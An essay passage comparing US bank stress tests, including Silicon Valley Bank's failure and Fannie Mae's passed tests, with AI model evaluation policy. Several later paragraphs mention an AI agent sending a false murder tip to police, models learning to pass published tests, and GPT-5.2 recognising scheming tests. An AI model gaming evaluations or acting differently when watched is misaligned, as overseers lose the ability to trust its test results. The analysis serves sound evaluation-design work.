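The US Federal Reserve first used such tests on the largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. Kohn and Liang (2019), in *Understanding the Effects of the U.S. Stress Tests*, explain how the later versions work. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario that includes unemployment, house prices and financial markets, applies it to every tested bank at once, and estimates each bank's losses and income. Unemployment in the scenario has to reach at least 10%, so the imagined shock is larger when the real economy is doing well. The result is the fall in the bank's capital ratio, which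 is its capital as a share of its assets, weighted by risk:

capital needed for the scenario = starting ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario

Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses 8 points, pays shareholders 2 as planned, and earns 4, so its ratio falls to 6%. The bank therefore needs 6 points of capital to survive the scenario, on top of the minimum that regulators always require.

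Kohn and Liang found that this figure rose from about 5% in 2014 to 6.25% in 2018 for the tested banks, even though it might have fallen because loans become safer as an economy grows. They think the tests helped keep capital high, but other new rules took effect in the same years, and banks were also choosing to rebuild capital. All 17 people they interviewed said the tests had greatly improved how banks manage risk. The interviewees included supervisors and bankers who had worked on the tests, so they knew the subject well but were not neutral.

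The tests also appear to have reduced lending. Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* that tested banks cut credit, particularly to riskier borrowers. *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, by Zeng and Shapiro, summarises the same research as showing higher charges on loans and less lending on credit cards and commercial property. Kohn and Liang argue that the reduction may be desirable because banks lent too freely before the crisis. They also report that smaller, untested banks seem to have taken on some small-business lending. Strict tests for a few AI companies could similarly push some customers towards less carefully tested models.

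### What Silicon Valley Bank showed about scenarios and coverage

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. It had invested deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

SVB had never undergone the regulator's stress test. According to the Federal Reserve, its first would have been in 2024. Under earlier rules it would have been in 2020, but a 2018 law and the rules that followed it raised the size at which testing began and gave growing banks time to prepare. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021.

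AI thresholds can leave similar gaps. OpenAI's new monitoring rule for training and evaluation covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agent that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic's standards. A two-year transition would also last longer than many models stay in use.

Stress-testing Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2022 might not have revealed its exposure to rising interest rates. According to Mises Wire, an economics opinion site, that year's severe scenario put the interest rate on ten-year government bonds at 0.7%. Falling rates would have made SVB's securities more valuable, so passing the test would not have shown that the bank could withstand rising rates.

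*Stress Testing* (Feldberg, 2024), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, recommends testing banks against several scenarios because crises tend to come from unexpected places. But Feldberg doubts that even a scenario with rising rates would have been enough to reveal SVB's weakness. He cites a banking industry group, which argued that higher rates would also have raised SVB's interest income and offset part of the loss. A narrower check would have worked better. An international standard, which US regulators never adopted, flags a bank if a sudden change in rates would reduce its value by more than 15% of its core capital. SVB's filings showed that a rise of two percentage points would cut the economic value of its equity by 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. The percentages have different bases, but Feldberg is certain that the bank would have failed the standard. A broad test can let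 good results in one area hide bad ones in another, as OpenAI's simulated coding tasks could have done for GPT-6 Astra.

SVB did have one test that gave a warning. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could meet sudden withdrawals. The Federal Reserve's review found that managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the problem. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The test gave about eight months' warning, far longer than the 14 days OpenAI had in June 2026, but this was not enough because supervisors kept gathering evidence.

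### Tests that the tested party can prepare for

From 2002 until they collapsed in 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that support much of the US mortgage market, passed the stress tests that Congress required. Federal Reserve economists cited by Feldberg say the tests missed the danger because the regulator never updated its model, although mortgage lending was changing quickly. They say changing the test was cumbersome because the law made the regulator publish all of it, including every scenario and estimate.

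Another drawback of publication is that a bank that knows the details can arrange its business to pass the test without becoming safer. Feldberg says that US regulators already reveal a lot and worries that further disclosure would make the tests even more routine, though he accepts that banks and investors need some information. AI developers face the same choice about publishing tests, because a model can learn in training to do well on published ones, even if nobody at the company intended it.

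A bank knows when it is being stress-tested, but it can't improve its result by behaving better during the test, because the regulator calculates what the scenario would do to the loans and investments the bank already holds. Most AI tests lack this protection. In a behavioural test, the model produces the evidence itself, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's scheming tests. Examining a model's internal activity would be the closest equivalent to the regulator's calculation, but current methods miss many planted behaviours and raise false alarms on harmless models. Until these methods improve, keeping scenarios secret will help less with AI than with banks, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen.
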